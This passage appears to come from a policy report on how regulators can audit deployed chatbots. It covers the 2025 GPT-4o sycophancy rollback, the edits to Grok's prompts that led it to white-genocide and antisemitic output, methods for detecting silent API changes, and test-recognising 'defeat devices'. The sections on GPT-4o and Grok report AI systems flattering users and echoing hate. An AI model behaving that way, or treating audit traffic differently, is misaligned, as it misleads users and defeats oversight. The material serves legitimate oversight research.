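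According to its announcement, the FTC wanted to know how the companies test for harm before and after release, limit harm to children, enforce age limits and use personal information from conversations. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they process what users type. Memory and age signals enter the system during that processing, where outside testers cannot observe them.

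The FTC does not have to publish the answers, and it released none in 2025. The law also forbids it from disclosing trade secrets. An earlier 6(b) study of social media and video streaming companies began in December 2020 and led to a public report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, after the companies have replaced the systems it describes.

States have gone to court instead. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

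### Comparing the routes to real context

Test accounts don't expose anyone's private life, and an auditor can set them up without the provider's help. They also allow controlled comparisons, such as two accounts that differ only in age. But the auditor invents both the user and the questions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate based the three children it invented on research into some of the worst harms teenagers face online, so its results can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently with real users.

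Donated conversations contain real questions and histories, but only from people willing to share them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited paid crowdworkers, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young and male. Zaman and Hoque studied 1,057 members of this panel, all adults, so the conversations can't show how ChatGPT treats a 13-year-old. People in a severe crisis are also unlikely to sign up for such a study.

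Donated chats expose private information even when the donors consent. Software removed names and email addresses from the panel's chats, but Zaman and Hoque still found personal health information in 21% of the conversations they examined. Only about 8% of the panel's conversations were mainly about health, so deleting those would probably leave much of this information in place. The chats also describe people who never agreed to take part. In Nigeria, for example, 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent.

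In principle, a regulator could order a company to provide a random sample of all users' conversations, including those of children and people in crisis, along with the memory and age estimate that the system used for each answer. Records from lawsuits are much less representative, because something has already gone badly wrong in those cases and each side chooses what to quote.

Internal records can also reveal faults that users don't notice. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe running a companion chatbot for nine colleagues for a month. The colleagues rated its memory at or above the middle of the scale. The logs and source code later showed that two of its three memory layers had never built up knowledge as designed. The software compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and the Japanese entries had no spaces.

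Compelled disclosure intrudes on privacy the most, since users have not agreed to it and may never learn of it. The same problem arose when a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of ChatGPT logs. A regulator could reduce the intrusion by having the provider rate a random sample of conversations itself, with the user context attached, and report only the totals. The regulator would then depend on the provider's ratings, unless its own staff could read some of the same conversations.

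## Two unannounced changes in 2025: GPT-4o and Grok

Some changes reach every user at once, whatever their history. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the weights of ChatGPT's default model (Wₜ in the formula), and for several days ChatGPT praised users excessively. Changes to the hidden instructions (Sₜ) of Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to ignore sources critical of Musk in February, bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May, and praise Hitler in July.

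### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to it in ChatGPT over the following year, all under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its engineers often test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one new model.

Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that the new signal and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

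The new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users a new version and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that several candidate models reached this stage. Users preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

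Accounts differ on what staff noticed when they tried the model by hand. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. An outsider would need the company's internal messages to resolve the disagreement.

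OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so no test score could have blocked the GPT-4o update for being sycophantic. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh good results on its other tests against a few people's impressions, and it released the update.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". OpenAI made no fuller announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little.

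Users complained right away. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Altman said on 29 April that all free users had the earlier version and that paying users would follow, in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

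The earlier version dated from late March and had a milder form of the same fault. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March update. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also said it would sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These commitments are voluntary, and most concern decisions that outsiders can't observe.

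### What a regulator would have known

For big launches, OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on its safety testing. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times since publishing its card, so the card would have given a regulator a description of an earlier version. Even a new card in April would have been little help, because it would have listed the tests the update passed and included no test for sycophancy.

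The regulator could have learned of the update from Altman's post on 25 April and of the flattery from users that weekend. OpenAI first gave a cause the following week, when it was already withdrawing the update. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI described the training and testing in detail on 2 May, but the tone team's objections did not become public until The New York Times reported them in November.

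A regulator with its own sycophancy test might have found the problem sooner if it had tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT, where OpenAI made the change. A dated GPT-4o snapshot on the API would have given the same answers as before.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

| 2025 | What changed | Time live | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A new line in the prompt about Musk and Donald Trump | Brief, exact time not given | An employee acted without approval |
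| 14 May | A new line dictating a response on a political topic | A few hours | An "unauthorized modification" |
| 7–8 July | A code update that added old instructions | 16 hours | Faulty update |

In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users see the prompt at the time. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI, and said that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out. He added in a post that "the system is working as it should" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

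The May change to Grok was easier to notice. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics. The next day, xAI said that someone had edited the prompt of its reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m., in violation of company policy. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, this person got around xAI's review process. The company promised to check edits more strictly, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

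In July, xAI first edited Grok's published prompt, telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Fortune (2025) reported this edit on 8 July. A separate code update began feeding Grok outdated instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI paused it.

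xAI apologised on 12 July and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Its staff had run ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which part matters, and had identified three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo hateful posts.

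Musk partly blamed the model. He wrote that day that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted by Maginative). The two explanations are compatible, since the effect of an instruction depends on the weights that process it. A regulator therefore can't judge a prompt without knowing which model it is used with.

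### Why a published prompt may not be the one in use

xAI was already publishing its prompts when the July incident happened. But the line about offending people appears nowhere in the published history, according to Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Anyone following the GitHub page would have seen the "politically incorrect" line and could reasonably have blamed that. xAI deleted it on 9 July, yet its explanation three days later named other lines. Both may have contributed, and outsiders can't rerun the experiment without the full set of instructions.

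The gap exists partly because xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public copy could be late or incomplete. Willison recommended updating the copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would prevent honest mistakes, but readers would still rely on xAI to link the page to the right system. The published files are also templates, which software fills in for each conversation. The July fault arose in software that ran before the bot, so even a correct copy of the template would not have revealed it.

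Asking the assistant for its prompt is not reliable either. A user who tried this with Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's $300-a-month version, got a refusal. Willison first took this for deliberate secrecy, then learned that it might be a display bug. The parts of a prompt that Grok did output may have come from a web search that found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt.

Published prompts are still useful for experiments. The New York Times sent 41 political questions to Grok through the API repeatedly, using a different past prompt each time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. With the May prompt, Grok avoided the question of whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more incidents. By 11 July, the edits had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half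 of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

The newspaper also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions, and that version gave much more neutral answers. A regulator that tested only the business version would have missed the slant in the Grok that people used on X. The experiment can trace a shift to a particular prompt, but it recreates what users saw only if xAI published the prompt it was actually using.

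### Auditing the text of a prompt

Providers edit system prompts frequently. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) shows published changes to Grok's prompt on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. The 12 July version again allowed politically incorrect answers, and the 15 July version instructed Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Most providers keep their prompts secret, partly to protect their methods and partly because a published prompt can help people get around the safeguards.

 

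Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, examined the system prompts of 88 products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A language model picked out relevant instructions and trained annotators checked them. Three experts labelled an instruction as working against users only if they all agreed. They found at least one such instruction in 34 products, for example "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant". All but one product also had instructions that protect users.

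The prompts came from six online collections of leaked or published prompts. For 50 of the 88 prompts, Lin and colleagues found one for the same product in another collection, but only 22 of those pairs matched by more than 70%. Some copies differed because they came from different dates or left out the descriptions of tools. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully verify whether the prompts are the versions in use.

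Even an authentic prompt can look safer than it is. xAI had to run experiments to identify an instruction to match the tone of a post as a cause of the July incident. The instruction doesn't mention politics or race, so an auditor who only reads prompts could easily approve it. Lin and colleagues propose that companies submit their prompts to independent auditors in confidence before release. The approval would apply only to the submitted text, which the company could change the same day.

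*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies that they may request system prompts when they buy language models. It also says agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components, though a vendor might not count a one-line prompt edit as either. The memo doesn't cover the assistants that the public uses, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

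### Why a prompt change is harder to catch

Additional training typically adjusts all of a model's weights, so it slightly shifts word probabilities in almost every answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) could detect a single step of extra training from the probabilities for the first word of a model's reply to the letter "x". The change to GPT-4o was also broad enough that ordinary users noticed it within a day or two, whatever they were asking about.

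A new line in a prompt can also shift these probabilities, but it may change the meaning of answers on only one subject. In February, a regulator could have asked Grok a thousand questions about health or elections and found nothing wrong. To find the change, it would have had to ask who spreads misinformation. The May change was easy to notice because Grok applied the instruction to questions about unrelated subjects, including baseball. If Grok had followed it only when asked about South Africa, users might have assumed that the answers reflected the model's own view.

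Prompt changes can also be short-lived. OpenAI's emergency edit to ChatGPT's prompt took effect on a Sunday night, and replacing the model took another day. Grok's July incident lasted 16 hours, so a brief test at one random moment each month would have had about a 2% chance of falling within it, and a daily test about 67%. The GPT-4o update was live for roughly four days, so a monthly test would have had a 13% chance of falling within that period, and a weekly test 57%.

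Testing more often helps the regulator catch a change sooner, but the regulator still has to guess what to test for. A complete record of prompt edits would remove the guesswork if it came from the software that assembles the prompts. xAI's public prompt page would not have been enough in July 2025, because the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's behavior came from a code update, and at least one of them never appeared on the page.

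## Monitoring 189 commercial model endpoints for changes

A regulator that can detect any shift in a model's output does not need to guess which subject a change will affect. Several research groups now check for such shifts from outside by sending the same short requests to an API for weeks or months and using statistics to decide whether the replies still come from the same system.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

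In July 2023, Fortune reported that ChatGPT's success rate on a simple maths problem had dropped from 98% to 2% within months (Confino, 2023). The figures came from the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the maths test were prime. GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, so its score fell even though it was guessing both times. Chen and colleagues added 500 non-primes in a revised version, and the score then fell only from 84% to 51%. Even that result depends on which non-primes they added. Narayanan and Kapoor had tried ones without small factors, which are harder to recognise, and found both snapshots equally bad.

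Chen and colleagues also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in the earlier snapshot to 10% in the June snapshot. The drop reflected a change in formatting rather than a loss of ability, because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70% between the two snapshots. OpenAI also openly offered the snapshots as separate versions, so the study did not show that a model had changed while keeping the same name.

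### Comparing two sets of answers

To detect a change, the auditor collects two sets of answers to the same prompts and tests whether both could have come from one probability distribution. The test produces a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value falls below a limit set in advance, often 5%, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ. The test does not measure whether the answers are better or worse.

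*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this idea to companies that sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The auditor gets one set of answers by running the published weights on its own computers and buys the other set from the company. The auditor can't run a closed model such as GPT-4 itself, so it can only compare an endpoint's answers with those the same endpoint gave earlier.

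Gao and colleagues compare two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token, a word or piece of a word. The test statistic is the average match within the first source's set of answers, plus the average match within the second source's set, minus twice the average match between the sets. If the two sources are identical, answers from different sets should match as often as answers from the same set, so the statistic should be close to zero.

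The researchers tried this on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantized, meaning that their weights were stored less precisely to save memory. Others had a watermark, a bias towards certain words that makes the text traceable. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4%, so the test detected a typical alteration in about three of every four trials.

In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed modifications that could affect the answers. One was Together AI, which Liang co-founded and whose endpoints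 all passed. The researchers say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

### One letter and its log probabilities

Frequent testing with full answers soon becomes expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal in the probabilities that a model calculates before it picks a token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually 5 to 20 of them, along with the reply. A token with a probability of 61%, for example, has a log probability of about −0.5. Log probabilities show how close the model came to picking other tokens, which the reply alone does not show.

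The auditor sends the letter "x", requests a reply of one token, and saves the log probabilities. These vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything, because servers process requests in batches and spread them over different chips. The auditor therefore repeats the request several times in each of two periods and averages the log probability of each token. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor fills the gap with the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher. The difference between the periods is then

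S = ( |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ| ) / n

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the first and second periods, and n is the number of tokens.

Here is an invented example with three tokens and three requests a day.

| Token | Monday | Monday's average | Thursday | Thursday's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
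| It | −1.60, −1.58, −1.62 | −1.60 | −1.40, −1.38, −1.42 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| You | −2.40, −2.36, −2.44 | −2.40 | −2.30, −2.34, −2.26 | −2.30 | 0.10 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.133. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor uses a permutation test, which randomly splits the six replies into two groups of three. Swapping Monday's first reply with Thursday's first, for instance, moves the averages closer together and lowers S to 0.044.

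There are 20 ways to split six replies between the two days, three to each day. Only the original grouping and the same grouping with the days swapped give an S as high as 0.133. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is too high to declare a change at the 5% level, even though the two days look clearly different. With ten replies a day, there are 184,756 possible groupings, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.001%. With that many groupings, a computer would try a random selection of them.

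### Accuracy and cost

To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They trained some versions further, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher difference score than an unchanged one when each is compared with the original. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

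| Method | Requests in each round | AUC | Cost of hourly rounds for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra exam | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The cost estimates are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Log probabilities were only slightly more accurate than the exam, and the margins of error overlap, so their lower cost is the clearer advantage. Using prompts longer than "x" improved the AUC by only about 0.01. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a lighter kind of training that changes the model much less. Every altered version had different weights, so the scores do not measure how well the method would detect a new line in a system prompt.

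### What happened at 189 endpoints

The researchers then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025, and collected over 1.7 million replies. They could not accept a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, because hourly testing would then raise a false alarm in about 438 of the 8,760 hours in a year, even on an endpoint that never changed.

They instead compared each 24 hours of replies with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The shift of 0.133 in the example would not have counted, so the field study was far less sensitive than the laboratory test.

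It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Deepseek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

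Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because companies that mainly host such models ran about four in five of the endpoints. A company hosting an open-weight model can quantize it, replace the software that runs it or add instructions, even though customers might expect these models to be especially stable because the published weights never change.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. One of them, the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, stayed steady from June to December 2025, while a GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure cloud showed a change. A regulator that relies on a stable snapshot therefore needs to know which company is serving it.

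After noticing changes, the researchers asked some providers about them in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' records, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 alarms were correct or how many changes the study missed.

### When the API returns only text

OpenRouter gives access to models from more than 60 providers. When Chauvin and colleagues checked it, only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach (23%) returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the reply.

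The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost equally probable, and tiny variations in the servers' calculations determine which one the model picks. The researchers call these prompts border inputs. Even a small change to the model usually makes one of the two tokens clearly more probable, so the model then picks the same one every time.

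To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that don't always get the same reply. It then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and later sends each one three more times to see whether the mix of replies has changed. Using several prompts matters because, even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt that gets two replies equally often will get the same reply all three times in a quarter of cases.

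On altered open-weight models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest text-only alternative, a version of model equality testing at zero temperature, reached 0.88 for $67. The team found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints it searched. It could not test two endpoints because their models began with hidden reasoning, so the auditor never saw the first token.

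In a separate trial, the team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which it matched to a public record. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model with twice as many parameters. The company had announced the switch in its changelog, but software that used the old name would have received the new model's answers without any warning in the reply. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin writes that the team is still monitoring many APIs and plans a website with live results.

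### Substituted models

A provider can save money by selling access to one model and serving a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own API on both a maths and a science test.

Other substitutions are harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantized versions. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking the models to identify themselves did not help either, because a system prompt can tell a model to give another name, and their answers almost never revealed whether they had been quantized.

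Cai and colleagues also got weaker results from model equality testing than its inventors had. On a smaller model, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized version. On a larger model, it could no longer detect the substitution when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized version. Log probabilities gave a stronger signal, but to use them an auditor needs the original weights for comparison and a provider willing to return the log probabilities. The team considers the most robust solution to be special hardware that can certify which model is running, though providers would have to adopt it.

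A quantized model may behave almost the same as the full version. In Cai and colleagues' tests, quantizing Llama 3 70B lowered its score on a general knowledge exam from 78.2% to 77.8%. A customer who paid for the full version has a reason to complain, but the regulator still has to find out whether the substitution affects safety.

Faults can affect part of the traffic too. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure worsened some of Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If those requests were affected at random, an auditor sending three requests would have had a 59% chance of getting only normal answers. With 24 requests, the chance would have fallen below 2%, but the auditor would still have had to distinguish a few bad answers from ordinary variation.

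*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a text-only method for detecting such mixtures. It asks the model for random numbers or strings, which different models produce in recognisably different ways. When 30% of requests went to a sufficiently different model, the method raised an alarm 85% of the time.

### What an alarm can mean

The same method found differences in 14 of 15 cases where two providers offered the same model. The causes were quantization and differences in the low-level software that runs the model, so a detected difference is weak evidence of fraud.

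Hardware can have the same effect. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the distribution of replies. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware supplier. A month earlier, the monitor had tracked several providers of one version of the Kimi K2 model. Almost every check at DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's creator, never triggered one.

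Some of the changes that trigger alarms probably make no difference to users. At one Chutes endpoint in the 189-endpoint study, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the provider had made a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens. Other changes matter but are legitimate. *AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers for substituting a model when they have only added their own system prompt.

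A regulator could respond to an alarm by repeating its safety tests and asking the provider what happened. At $0.14 each, monitoring all 189 endpoints would cost about $26 a year, so the regulator could spend its budget on this follow-up. But if the provider refuses to answer, as Lambda and Nebius did, the regulator needs legal powers to learn the cause.

The absence of an alarm does not prove that an endpoint is unchanged. Gao and colleagues' test compares answers to a few prompts, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass does not certify that the provider is serving the right model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that settings can differ by region, user group or subscription, so the result also applies only to the auditor's own requests.

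### Test traffic and the chat app

A provider could also recognise an auditor's requests and treat them differently from those of its customers. In a similar case in 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, after independent researchers had measured much higher emissions on the road (Ferrara, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, 2026). Repeated single-letter requests are easy to recognise, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses questions that resemble those of ordinary users. Chauvin and colleagues expect that being caught giving auditors special treatment would damage a provider's reputation more than failing to announce an update.

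Ordinary product decisions can also make monitoring harder. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the same prices, this would raise the cost of hourly monitoring from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year. A provider that stopped returning log probabilities would cause a bigger problem. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service among those that returned none.

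All of these methods monitor the API, so they leave out web search, stored memories and the chat app's own instructions. The cheapest ones can't be used unchanged in the app, because users there usually can't see log probabilities or set the temperature. Gao and colleagues' comparison of full answers could in principle work there, using earlier answers from the app as the reference. Collecting its 250 answers would take about five hours at the limit Wang, Baumann and colleagues set themselves in the chat apps, which was 150 questions every three hours. A change in any layer of the deployed system could then cause an alarm.

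## Linking a published safety report to the running system

Monitoring can reveal that an endpoint has changed since last week, but it can't show that the endpoint ever served the system in the provider's safety report. For that, a regulator needs a checkable link from the system in the report to the system now answering users. This link would serve as a chain of custody, which in a criminal trial is the record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence, so that the court knows the knife it is shown is the one the police found.

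### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall looked for this link at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and at seven hosts that serve models from several companies. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs and safety tests, plus four for hosts only. One rater answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 evidence entries supported the scores.

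The nine companies averaged 44.4% of the available points. Meta scored lowest, at 22%, while Cohere and OpenAI scored highest, at 63% and 62%. The totals also include points for less important things, such as how many days' notice customers get before a company retires a model, so the answers to individual questions are more useful.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
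| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, partially |
| A way to check that an API answer came from the tested system | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the chat app | 0 of 7 |

The last row leaves out two companies that have no comparable chat app. A zero means the public cannot check whether a company serves what it tested, and is not evidence that it serves something else.

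OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines whose contents change over time. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't identify which snapshot the scores came from. If an auditor tests the August snapshot and gets worse results, OpenAI's scores may be wrong, or they may describe another version. Naming the snapshot would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI fills in the model name in API replies, so the auditor would still have to trust that the named snapshot produced them.

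Anthropic came closest to making this link. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name in the API. But for some dangerous abilities, the card gives the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious estimate of the worst case, but it does not describe any one system that the public can use.

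A general model name can also stay in use across many releases. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and in nineteen months the name covered ten documented releases. DeepSeek listed these releases publicly, but a test report that mentions only "deepseek-chat" could describe any of the ten.

The same model can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to GPT-5 by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states how precisely it stores each model's weights. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service planned to keep it until 10 September, so a regulator could not treat the retirement as the end of the model's use.

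### The Llama 4 version on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta released an open-weight model called Llama 4 Maverick and announced a rating of 1417 on the site, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* first credited the released model with this rank, then added a correction, because Meta's announcement had attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model.

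In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to please human voters. It then tested the model that Meta had released, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top, and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

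The mismatch came to light within days because the released model's weights were public, so LMArena could test that model. With a closed model, it could have tested only what Meta chose to offer. The 1417 rating was genuine, and Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but a reader could easily attribute the rating to the released model.

### When a change should require disclosure or new tests

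AI rules often require a provider to act after a "material" or "substantial" change, but rarely define what counts as one. The European Commission's guidelines give a rough threshold in computing power, which mainly suits changes made through further training. None of the 2025 edits to Grok's instructions would have reached such a threshold, because they involved no training.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty.

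| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move beyond a set limit, refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, routing or tools | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

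They do not specify the exact limits. Outsiders could check for drift with statistical tests, but the component trigger depends on the provider's honesty and knowledge of its own system.

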